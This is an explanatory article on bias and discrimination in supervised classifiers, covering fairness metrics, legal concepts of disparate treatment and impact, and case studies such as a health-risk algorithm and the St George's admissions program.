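# Bias and discrimination in supervised classifiers: fairness criteria, data remedies and what data scientists are taught

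## What a classifier does and what counts as discrimination

A supervised classifier is a rule, learned from past cases with known outcomes, that sorts new cases into categories. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to screen job applications. A classifier can treat one group of people worse than another even when its builders didn't intend it. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed rival numerical definitions of a fair classifier, and in most realistic cases several of these can't be satisfied at the same time. The data scientists who build the systems often have to choose among the definitions, and their teachers disagree about how much of the subject a technical degree should cover.

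### Learning a rule from past cases

Suppose a bank has records of several thousand old loans. Each record contains facts from the borrower's application form, such as income and existing debts, and the loan's outcome, repaid or not repaid. The facts from the form are the features, and the outcome is the label. One borrower's features and label make a training example, and all the examples together are the training data.

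The simplest way to learn from such records would be a lookup table. For each new applicant, the bank would find every past borrower with exactly the same features and calculate the share who repaid. If 80 out of 100 did, the new applicant would get a score of 0.8. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the ideal score as the frequency of the outcome among people who share the same observed features. But twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, and a bank with a few thousand old loans will have no match for most of them. A learning algorithm therefore approximates the ideal score by picking, from some family of formulas, the one whose scores come closest to the labels in the training data. One old method counts "repaid" as 1 and "not repaid" as 0, and picks the formula with the smallest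 sum of squared differences between scores and labels. The formula can score even an applicant unlike any the bank has seen.

Building and using a classifier involves two programs, which people often confuse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) call them the "trainer" and the "screener" in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The trainer takes in past cases and produces a formula. That formula is the screener, which takes in one applicant's data and returns a score. Someone who asks whether "the algorithm" discriminates may need to look at the screener, or at what people gave the trainer, including the outcome they chose to predict.

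To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold above which it approves the loan. The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a loan that goes bad costs the bank *c*, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it *d*. Approving an applicant with score *s* then has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × *c*, and refusing has an expected cost of *s* × *d*. Approving is cheaper whenever *s* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *d*). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold is 0.8. Someone at the bank has to set these costs, because the repayment records don't determine them.

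### The loan example

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) includes race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age among the protected attributes in American lending. The lender's classifier does not use group membership as a feature. It gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. Both are accurate in each group, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, and 20% of those who score 0.2 would. The lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5.

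In group A, 600 people score 0.8 and 400 score 0.2. The lender approves the 600, of whom 480 would repay and 120 would not. It refuses the 400, of whom 80 would repay and 320 would not.

| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (score 0.8) | 480 true positives | 120 false positives | 600 |
| Refused (score 0.2) | 80 false negatives | 320 true negatives | 400 |
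| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

In group B only 300 people score 0.8, and 700 score 0.2. The same multiplication gives:

| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (score 0.8) | 240 true positives | 60 false positives | 300 |
| Refused (score 0.2) | 140 false negatives | 560 true negatives | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means the lender approved the loan, and "true" or "false" means the decision was right or wrong about repayment. The bottom row of each table gives the group's base rate, which is the share of its members who have the outcome the classifier predicts. The base rate is 56% in A and 38% in B. The other standard measures are all fractions calculated from the numbers above.

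| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share approved | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, the share approved | 480/560 = 85.7% | 240/380 = 63.2% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would not repay, the share approved | 120/440 = 27.3% | 60/620 = 9.7% |
| Precision | Of those approved, the share who would repay | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
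| Accuracy | Of all decisions, the share that were right | 800/1,000 = 80% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, which here is the number of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate divides that number by all applicants who would repay, while precision divides it by all approved applicants. An applicant who would repay has a six in seven chance of getting the loan in group A, but less than a two in three chance in group B. A loan officer who follows up only the approved loans will miss this large gap, because four out of five borrowers repay in each group.

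Accuracy, the measure people usually check first, would hide how differently the lender's mistakes affect the two groups, even if it were calculated separately for each. The lender makes 200 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 80% in both. In A, 120 of the mistakes are loans to people who will default, which favour the applicant. In B, 140 are refusals of people who would have repaid, which go against the applicant.

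Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority group. If a classifier is right about 90% of a majority of 9,000 people but only half of a minority of 1,000, no better than a coin toss, its overall accuracy is still 86%. A useless rule can also have high accuracy. The textbook chapter gives the example of predicting that each person will not have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year, which is nearly always right.

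The example is simpler than real lending. It includes the outcomes of people whom the lender refused, which a real lender never observes. It also assumes that the decision has no effect on the outcome. *Classification* notes that this assumption often fails. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in with help, and the student then stays. The groups in the example are also large enough for the percentages to be meaningful. By contrast, *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's online course book, uses invented hiring data for practice in which one subgroup (non-binary applicants with the top test score) has 22 members. The model selects five of them, and selecting one more would raise the rate from 23% to 27%.

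### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The tables alone do not establish that the lender has discriminated in the legal sense. A gap in outcomes is where a legal inquiry starts, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe the rest of the inquiry as a problem of attribution. The gap might come from the screening rule, the outcome its builders chose to predict, or the features they supplied. It might also come from real differences between the groups that arose long before anyone applied, such as worse schooling for one group.

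American law has two concepts of discrimination. The first is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A notice that no women may apply is the clearest case. More often the rule looks neutral, and a court has to ask whether the decision-maker chose it because of its harm to a group or merely in spite of that harm. A lender could penalise certain postcodes to keep out group B, for example. The postcode would then be a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, the official commentary on the American rules for evaluating credit applications, treats neutral criteria as unlawful when a lender uses them as proxies on purpose.

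Disparate treatment does not require hostility. An employer with sound statistics showing that women leave the workforce more often than men still may not mark women down for it. Likewise, in the loan example, group B's base rate is lower, 38% against 56%, but a lender who took points off every applicant from B for that reason would still be engaging in disparate treatment.

The second concept is disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. It goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power openly restricted Black employees at one North Carolina power station to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On the day the employment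 provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any department but Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements, and the appeals court held that this was enough to make them lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lack of discriminatory intent was not enough. Both requirements disqualified Black workers at a substantially higher rate, and the company had not shown that either had much to do with doing the job well. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions. A test with a pass mark is a score with a threshold, so the same reasoning applies to classifiers with little change.

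Whether a classifier is justified can depend on the alternatives available. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a property firm whose hiring model predicts each candidate's first-year sales. The model treats men and women alike, but the choice of first-year sales as the target disadvantages women. If experts then showed that predicting sales over two years would avoid this effect and cost the firm almost nothing, the firm would have a hard time defending its original target.

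Lawyers disagree about what the doctrine is for. Some see it as a way to catch hidden motives, since a manager who cannot give a good neutral reason for a practice that shuts women out may have a bad one. Others think it aims to stop practices that keep traditionally subordinated groups where they are, whatever the motive, unless there is a strong independent case for the practice. If nobody designed a classifier with ill intent, there is little to object to on the first view but just as much on the second.

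European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) deals with racial and ethnic origin, and covers employment and publicly available goods and services. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated worse, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person in a similar position is, was or would be. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that point to discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. National rules may let claimants use statistics to establish those facts.

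The lender does not look at group membership and holds everyone to one threshold, so on its face there is no disparate treatment. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, so its members could complain of disparate impact, and the lender would reply that its scores predict repayment equally well for both groups. (Whether American credit law recognises disparate impact is now in dispute. The CFPB ruled in April 2026 that it does not, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a suit against the change.) We cannot tell from the percentages in the tables whether the lender's reply justifies the difference in approval rates. Weerts similarly warns her students that equal selection rates are only loosely inspired by these legal concepts, and that achieving them does not make a system lawful.

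### Three senses of "bias"

Much of the quarrelling over biased algorithms comes from the word "bias", which statisticians, lawyers and moral philosophers all use for different things.

In statistics the word carries no blame. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, picks out two kinds that matter for machine learning. Selection bias arises when members of a population do not have equal chances of ending up in the sample, as when someone pins the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a notice board and recruits mostly tall people. Estimator bias is a gap between a quantity in the sample and the same quantity in the whole population. (Statisticians are usually stricter than this and keep the term for a gap that would persist on average over many samples, since any single sample will be off by a little.)

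A decision is biased in the legal sense if it amounts to discrimination under a statute, as defined by the case law and directives in the last few pages. The moral sense is wider and covers wrongs whether or not they are illegal. Stinson takes it from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

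Stinson's best example is alphabetical order. School boards in the Toronto area used it in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes, but they could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian, so a rule that nobody would call racist made pupils from mainly one ethnic group miss two weeks of school. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting was just as lopsided, but nobody was disadvantaged, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. Whether the rule was biased in the moral sense depended on what people used it to distribute.

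A purely technical choice can have the same kind of effect. Designers often build a classifier to maximise average accuracy. Stinson argues that this is a decision in favour of the majority, because the average improves most when the classifier works well for the largest group. That decision can lead to results like those of the classifier with 86% accuracy that did no better than chance for the minority.

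The lender's scores, by contrast, have no statistical bias. Added up, they predict 560 repayments in group A and 380 in group B, exactly the numbers who would repay. A statistician could fairly call the classifier unbiased, but one of the 140 people in group B who were refused a loan they would have repaid could call it biased in a sense that these totals don't measure.

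## How training data and learning produce discriminatory outcomes

The loan example assumed scores that were accurate in both groups. A real lender must build its scores from the records it has, and people make choices at every step that can put one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Lawyers usually take their list of those steps from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article that Kim and Eisler (2026) still cite for the mechanisms. Barocas and Selbst had already presented the argument to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They thought that learning from data could reduce discrimination in hiring, but would not do so automatically. They also described "masking", in which a prejudiced employer uses proxies on purpose. They worried less about masking than about unintentional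 discrimination, because discrimination in employment is already so hard to prove that such an employer would gain little from hiding it.

### Choosing what to predict

A lender who wants good borrowers must first define "good" by something that can be recorded. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, point out that creditworthiness is a concept lenders made up in order to lend, not an intrinsic property that people have or lack.

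The lender in our example could label borrowers good if they repay in full, or only if they also never pay late. Suppose that 56 of the 560 people in group A who would repay have at least one late month, as do 95 of the 380 in group B, because irregular pay is more common there. The stricter label lowers the base rate from 56% to 50.4% in A and from 38% to 28.5% in B. Group B's base rate drops from 68% of group A's to 57%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

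A study of American health care shows how much this choice can matter. Hospitals and insurers there run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so a commercial algorithm scores patients to find those with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in full in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data science course.

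The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and compare them with the patients' later health. The inputs did not include race, and the target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and lower trust in the health system. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off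 for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs found in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions found there | Black share of the top group |
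|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was the best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and the differences in performance were modest. But the Black share of the patients ranked highest was nearly twice as high under one model as under another. The study's more famous figure comes from a simulation, in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off for automatic referral replaced healthier White patients above it until the two were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%, and none of the three models came close to that result.

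Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

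Later researchers have used the case to test their ideas. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which features a developer should include when the label is only a proxy for what matters. Including more features is not obviously better. Distance from a hospital, for example, might help to predict costs because people who live far away go less often, but a model that used it would give remote patients lower risk scores than equally ill patients who live nearby.

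*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests whether a developer could spot a bad label before building a model. The test used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, from 3% of the available data. For each of the three labels, the researchers compared a measure of how readily a model learns the label in each racial group. This sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew from the 2019 study which label should come out worst.

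### Labels that record other people's decisions

Many labels record someone else's decision, such as a manager's rating or a teacher's mark, rather than a fact about the person, such as whether a patient fell ill. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A model that learns from those rejections will reject such graduates too, and it will look accurate when the employer checks it against the old decisions.

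In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London developed and used a program that imitated how its staff screened applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them without an interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the people who read the applications, studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote a program to imitate them, hoping to save time and make selection more consistent. In 1979 both the program and the panel graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. It was not strictly a supervised classifier, because Franglen wrote the rules himself, but he did by hand what a training algorithm does, using the panel's gradings as labels.

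The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview this way. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

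The agreement of 90 to 95% had convinced the administrators that the program could replace the selectors, but it also meant that Franglen had faithfully copied the panel, including its prejudice. The editorial stressed that the program had added no prejudice of its own. It also noted that 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London school. IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had written its prejudices down, where investigators could read them.

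*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 British medical schools in 1990. The Independent reported that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to be accepted at 12 of the 28, although there was less discrimination than in 1986 and women were no longer at a disadvantage. Human selectors therefore can't be assumed to be a fair benchmark. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially unequal than human underwriting.

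Crime data have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Nobody can record everyone who commits a crime, so developers use arrests as the label, which affects risk scores for defendants, including COMPAS (discussed in a later section). For example, two districts might each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit the same offence in a year. If the police send twice as many patrols to the first district, they might arrest 40 people there and 20 in the second. A classifier trained on these records will give residents a risk of 4% in the first district and 2% in the second. These figures match the arrest rates, but they understate the rate of offending, which is 10% in both districts, and they understate it more in the second.

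### Who is missing from the records

Even when the labels are correct, the people in the records may not resemble the people the classifier will be applied to. Boston's smartphone app Street Bump used phone sensors to detect potholes and report them to the city. Smartphones were more common in wealthier areas, so the app would find more potholes there, and roads in areas with many poor or elderly residents could look smoother than they were.

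An employer that has seldom hired older people will have few records of older people doing well. If those few older employees have different backgrounds from the successful younger staff, it will be much easier to train a model to predict success among younger people than among older people.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified photographed faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

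Stinson attributes the gap to a shortage of Black and female faces in the training data. This is the most likely explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru's audit could not establish it because they tested finished products from outside. Obermeyer and colleagues make the general point that researchers can only guess at the mechanism without access to the training data and the target.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 2018 products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies from the first audit had released new versions, which had error rates of 1.5% to 17% on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on the same group. The three companies' results show that companies could reduce the gap quickly once someone had published it.

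### Coarse features and proxies

A classifier can also go wrong because its features are less informative about one group than another. Recruiters give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may be a poor indicator of the applicant's skills. Barocas and Selbst note that members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a recruiter who relies on reputation will overlook more of the able applicants from those groups. The employer could collect better information, but can use reputation for free.

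In the loan example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group B have no credit history, and that with a full history half of them would score 0.8 and half 0.2. The lender can't tell the two halves apart, so all 300 get a score of 0.5, the average of the two. The lender approves only scores above 0.5 and therefore refuses them all. Approvals in group B drop from 300 to 150, and the true positive rate drops from 63.2% to 31.6%, because the lender now approves only 120 of the 380 people who would repay. Precision is still 80%, and every score is still accurate in the sense the example began with, since half of the people who score 0.5 would repay.

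Deleting the protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination, though it is many people's first suggestion. The health algorithm never used race and still discriminated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) attributes this failure to proxies, which are other features that carry the deleted information. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that an address often predicts race with relatively high accuracy.

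Several weak proxies together can reveal a person's group more accurately than any one of them alone. Suppose the lender's two groups are the same size, and that 80% of group A live in the north of a city and 80% of group B in the south. Guessing someone's group from their address is then right 80% of the time. With two more equally informative features, and all three unrelated within each group, the majority guess is right about 90% of the time. A learning algorithm need not guess the group explicitly. If group membership helps to predict the label, a formula that reduces error will tend to give weight to its proxies.

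Ferrara describes a way to check whether a model treats groups differently. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from those contributions alone. If the second classifier does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. This can happen even when selection rates are equal, because a feature that helps a group can offset one that harms it.

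Deleting the proxies as well can make a model less accurate, because some of them are useful predictors. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Where people live is often closely tied to their race, so Evolv dropped the feature, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst knew of no obvious rule for how strong the link to a protected group must be before a useful feature becomes unacceptable. They also thought that American employment law handles such cases badly. A court can fault a model for being inaccurate, but a model that uses a good proxy is accurate, and accuracy is much of what an employer must demonstrate under the law.

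### A model fitted to the majority

A numerical example illustrates Stinson's point that a classifier built for average accuracy favours the majority. Suppose a lender has 900 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, and decides to use a rule based only on whether the borrower changed jobs in the past year. In group A, 810 of the 900 fit the pattern that job-changers default and the others repay. Group B consists of seasonal workers, for whom a new job is a sign of steady work, and 90 of the 100 fit the opposite pattern.

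The learner has two candidate rules. "Refuse job-changers" is correct for 810 of the 900 people in group A and 10 of the 100 in group B, or 820 in all. "Approve only job-changers" is correct for 180. The learner picks the first rule because it is correct for more people overall, but its accuracy is 90% in group A and 10% in group B.

Adding more people from group B does not help as long as group A is larger, and once B is larger, the learned rule reverses and misclassifies people in group A. A rule that lets a job change count differently for seasonal workers does help. If the old records already show who does seasonal work, such a rule classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly. But seasonal work is a perfect proxy for group B here, so a lender who had deleted every proxy as a precaution could not use this rule.

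### Outcomes that nobody observes

After the bank starts using the classifier, its lending decisions determine which new repayment records it gets. In the loan example, the bank will learn whether the 300 people it approved in group B repay, but it won't find out that 140 of the 700 it refused would have repaid.

A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so it tends to correct scores that are too high, while scores that are too low can last indefinitely. Suppose the lender gives 100 people a score of 0.7 when only 20% of them would repay. It approves them all, about 80 default, and the next version of the model will score such people lower. Now suppose it gives 100 people a score of 0.2 when 70% would repay. It refuses them all and never learns that most of them would have repaid. If a group's scores start too low, they can therefore stay too low for years, even if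 the lender retrains its model every month on accurate data. The lender could check by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, but it would have to accept some losses.

Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Zillow, a property company that publishes estimates of home sale prices. A low estimate can put off buyers, which lowers the price and makes the estimate look right.

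Both effects can occur together in police records. Suppose the city in the two-district example now allocates patrols in proportion to predicted risk. Again, the first district gets two-thirds of the patrols, and the police arrest 40 people there and 20 in the other. The new data seem to confirm the prediction, and the two-to-one ratio of arrests persists even though the districts have equal numbers of offenders.

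### Is the bias in the data or in the algorithm?

In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He wrote that the program's makers had trained it mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, disagreed publicly, and the argument has continued since.

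There is a good case for LeCun's side. A fitting procedure such as least squares does not refer to any group. If we swapped the groups in the training data, the disadvantage would swap too, so it is hard to see how the procedure itself could favour one of them. The health study provides evidence from a real system, in which the manufacturer and the researchers removed 84% of the measured bias by changing only the label and keeping the sample, features and training process the same. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers should change the labels in their training data and need not change how they fit their models.

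Stinson takes the other side, arguing that an algorithm can be unfair even when nothing is wrong with the data. Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task. This falls between bare mathematics, which obviously can't be biased, and a whole decision system in use, which obviously can. When the Toronto school boards sorted pupils alphabetically, for instance, the rule was unfair even though the surnames contained no error to correct.

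Stinson's most telling example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, whose A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Officials used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The model used every school's past exam results, so no group was missing from the data, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' marks. But it tied each pupil's grade closely to the school's record. If no one at a school had ever earned the top grade, no one there could get it in 2020, however good their work. Pupils at private schools gained on average, while those at state schools in poor areas lost.

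Another example is the k-means algorithm, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, each with a centre, and keeps the total distance from the points to their centres small. Ghadiri and colleagues, whose work Stinson describes, ran it on artificial data with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, setting the number of clusters to two. The algorithm put both centres inside the large group. A small change to the quantity it minimised gave each group its own centre. K-means isn't a supervised classifier, but the rule about job-changers goes wrong for the same reason, and in both cases changing the design helps where more data would not.

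LeCun's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement. The symmetry argument shows only that a procedure doesn't favour a group by name. A procedure that favours whichever group is larger will harm minorities wherever it is used, and someone chose it. On the other hand, the clearest evidence from a commercial system points to the data, because in the health case only the label changed. The face programs improved too, but the audits could not isolate the cause. (An experiment that varied the data and the programmers separately comes up in the section on what teaching changes.)

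Part of the disagreement is about whether the choice of label belongs to the data or to the algorithm's development. Obermeyer and colleagues count it as data, but they also call it perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm, and a developer makes that decision. Stinson suggests separating where a bias is located from who is to blame for it. In the health case, the bias was in the labels, but it is harder to say whether the manufacturer was careless, because predicting cost was standard across the industry and the programme was partly meant to save money.

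## The case for equal selection rates

The researchers in the health study could replace a bad label because the hospital also kept records of its patients' illnesses. An employer whose only records are its managers' old decisions has no better label, but it can still measure what share of each group its classifier selects. Demographic parity requires these selection rates to be equal. Its supporters value it largely because checking it doesn't require trusting a label.

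### Measuring the gap

Analysts report the gap as a difference or as a ratio. The difference is the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's, and it is zero at parity. The ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, and it is 1 at parity. The lender in our example approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5.

The difference between two groups' selection rates can suggest a very different level of disparity from their ratio. If a lender approved 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the difference would be two percentage points and the ratio 0.98. The same lender would refuse 2% of A and 4% of B, and the ratio of the refusal rates would be 0.5. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore needs to say which outcome the rates measure.

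A third way to state the criterion is that each group's share of the people selected must match its share of the pool. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this is equivalent to equal selection rates. Group B makes up half of the lender's applicants but a third of its borrowers, so the lender's selection rates are unequal. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing these shares where officials use profiling to pick people for closer investigation. Like the lender, these officials have no labels for the people they pass over.

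Comparing overall selection rates can mislead when groups apply for different things. In 1973, men who applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley were more likely to get in than women. Yet only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men, according to *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second, 52 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women get in.

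Conditional demographic parity deals with such cases. It requires equal selection rates only among people who share a characteristic that can justify different rates, such as the department they applied to. *Group Fairness Metrics* traces the idea to Kamiran and colleagues and tries it on the invented hiring data, with the score on a job-related test as that characteristic. Among applicants with the top score, the model still selects 56% of men and 35% of women, so differences in test scores can't explain this gap.

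The gap we find between groups depends on what we accept as a justification for treating applicants differently. If we compare only applicants with the same credit score, our lender has no gap, because it approves everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores 0.2. But any lender with a single threshold would pass that test, even one whose scores penalised group B's postcodes on purpose.

### The four-fifths rule

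The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on them. The Guidelines contain the best-known numerical test for unequal selection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for the kind of disparity at issue in *Griggs*.

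The rule covers employment, so it would not apply to our lender, but the same calculation works for loans. The highest approval rate is 60%, and four-fifths of that is 48%. Group B's rate of 30% is well below this threshold. To pass, the lender would have to approve 480 people from group B instead of 300.

The word "generally" makes this a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the claimant must still connect it to the employer's practice. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse impact law may apply to AI hiring tools. The Guidelines may not last much longer, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has declared that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law.

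The four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples. Suppose an employer tosses a coin for each of ten men and ten women and hires those who get heads. Both sexes have the same chance of being hired, but 56% of the time one sex's hiring rate will be below four-fifths of the other's. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women this would almost never happen. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations and found that the rule often indicated adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ.

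Large samples have the opposite problem. A lender that approved 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B would pass with a ratio of 0.83, although chance would hardly ever produce a gap that size. This is why the Guidelines allow statistical tests.

Software developers often treat a selection-rate ratio above 0.8 as proof that a model is fair. Fairlearn rightly calls this misuse, because the threshold was only ever used to prompt scrutiny in one branch of American law.

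### When the labels carry the injustice

The argument for equal selection rates is strongest when the labels record biased decisions. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 who would do a job well. Past managers recognised 450 of the able people in group A but only 250 of those in B, and they rated everyone else unsuitable. A classifier that learned these ratings perfectly would select 450 people from A and 250 from B.

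This classifier would pass every check that uses the managers' ratings, with accuracy, precision and true positive rate all at 100% in both groups. But its selection rates are 45% and 25%, a ratio of 0.56, which anyone can calculate without the ratings. At St George's, a simple count of interviews by type of surname would have given the administrators a reason to worry.

The example works because both groups have 500 able people. If they had 450 and 250, the managers would have been right about everyone, and the records would contain the same numbers. So concluding that something is wrong because the rates differ requires a further assumption about the groups.

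*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out that assumption formally. It distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the measurements it has (the observed space) and the decisions it makes (the decision space). For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but have only the applicant's answers to a survey about it.

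One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the qualities they are meant to capture. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same spread of those qualities, so a large gap in the measurements must come from how they were made. As an example of faulty measurement, Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, functioned differently for African American test-takers.

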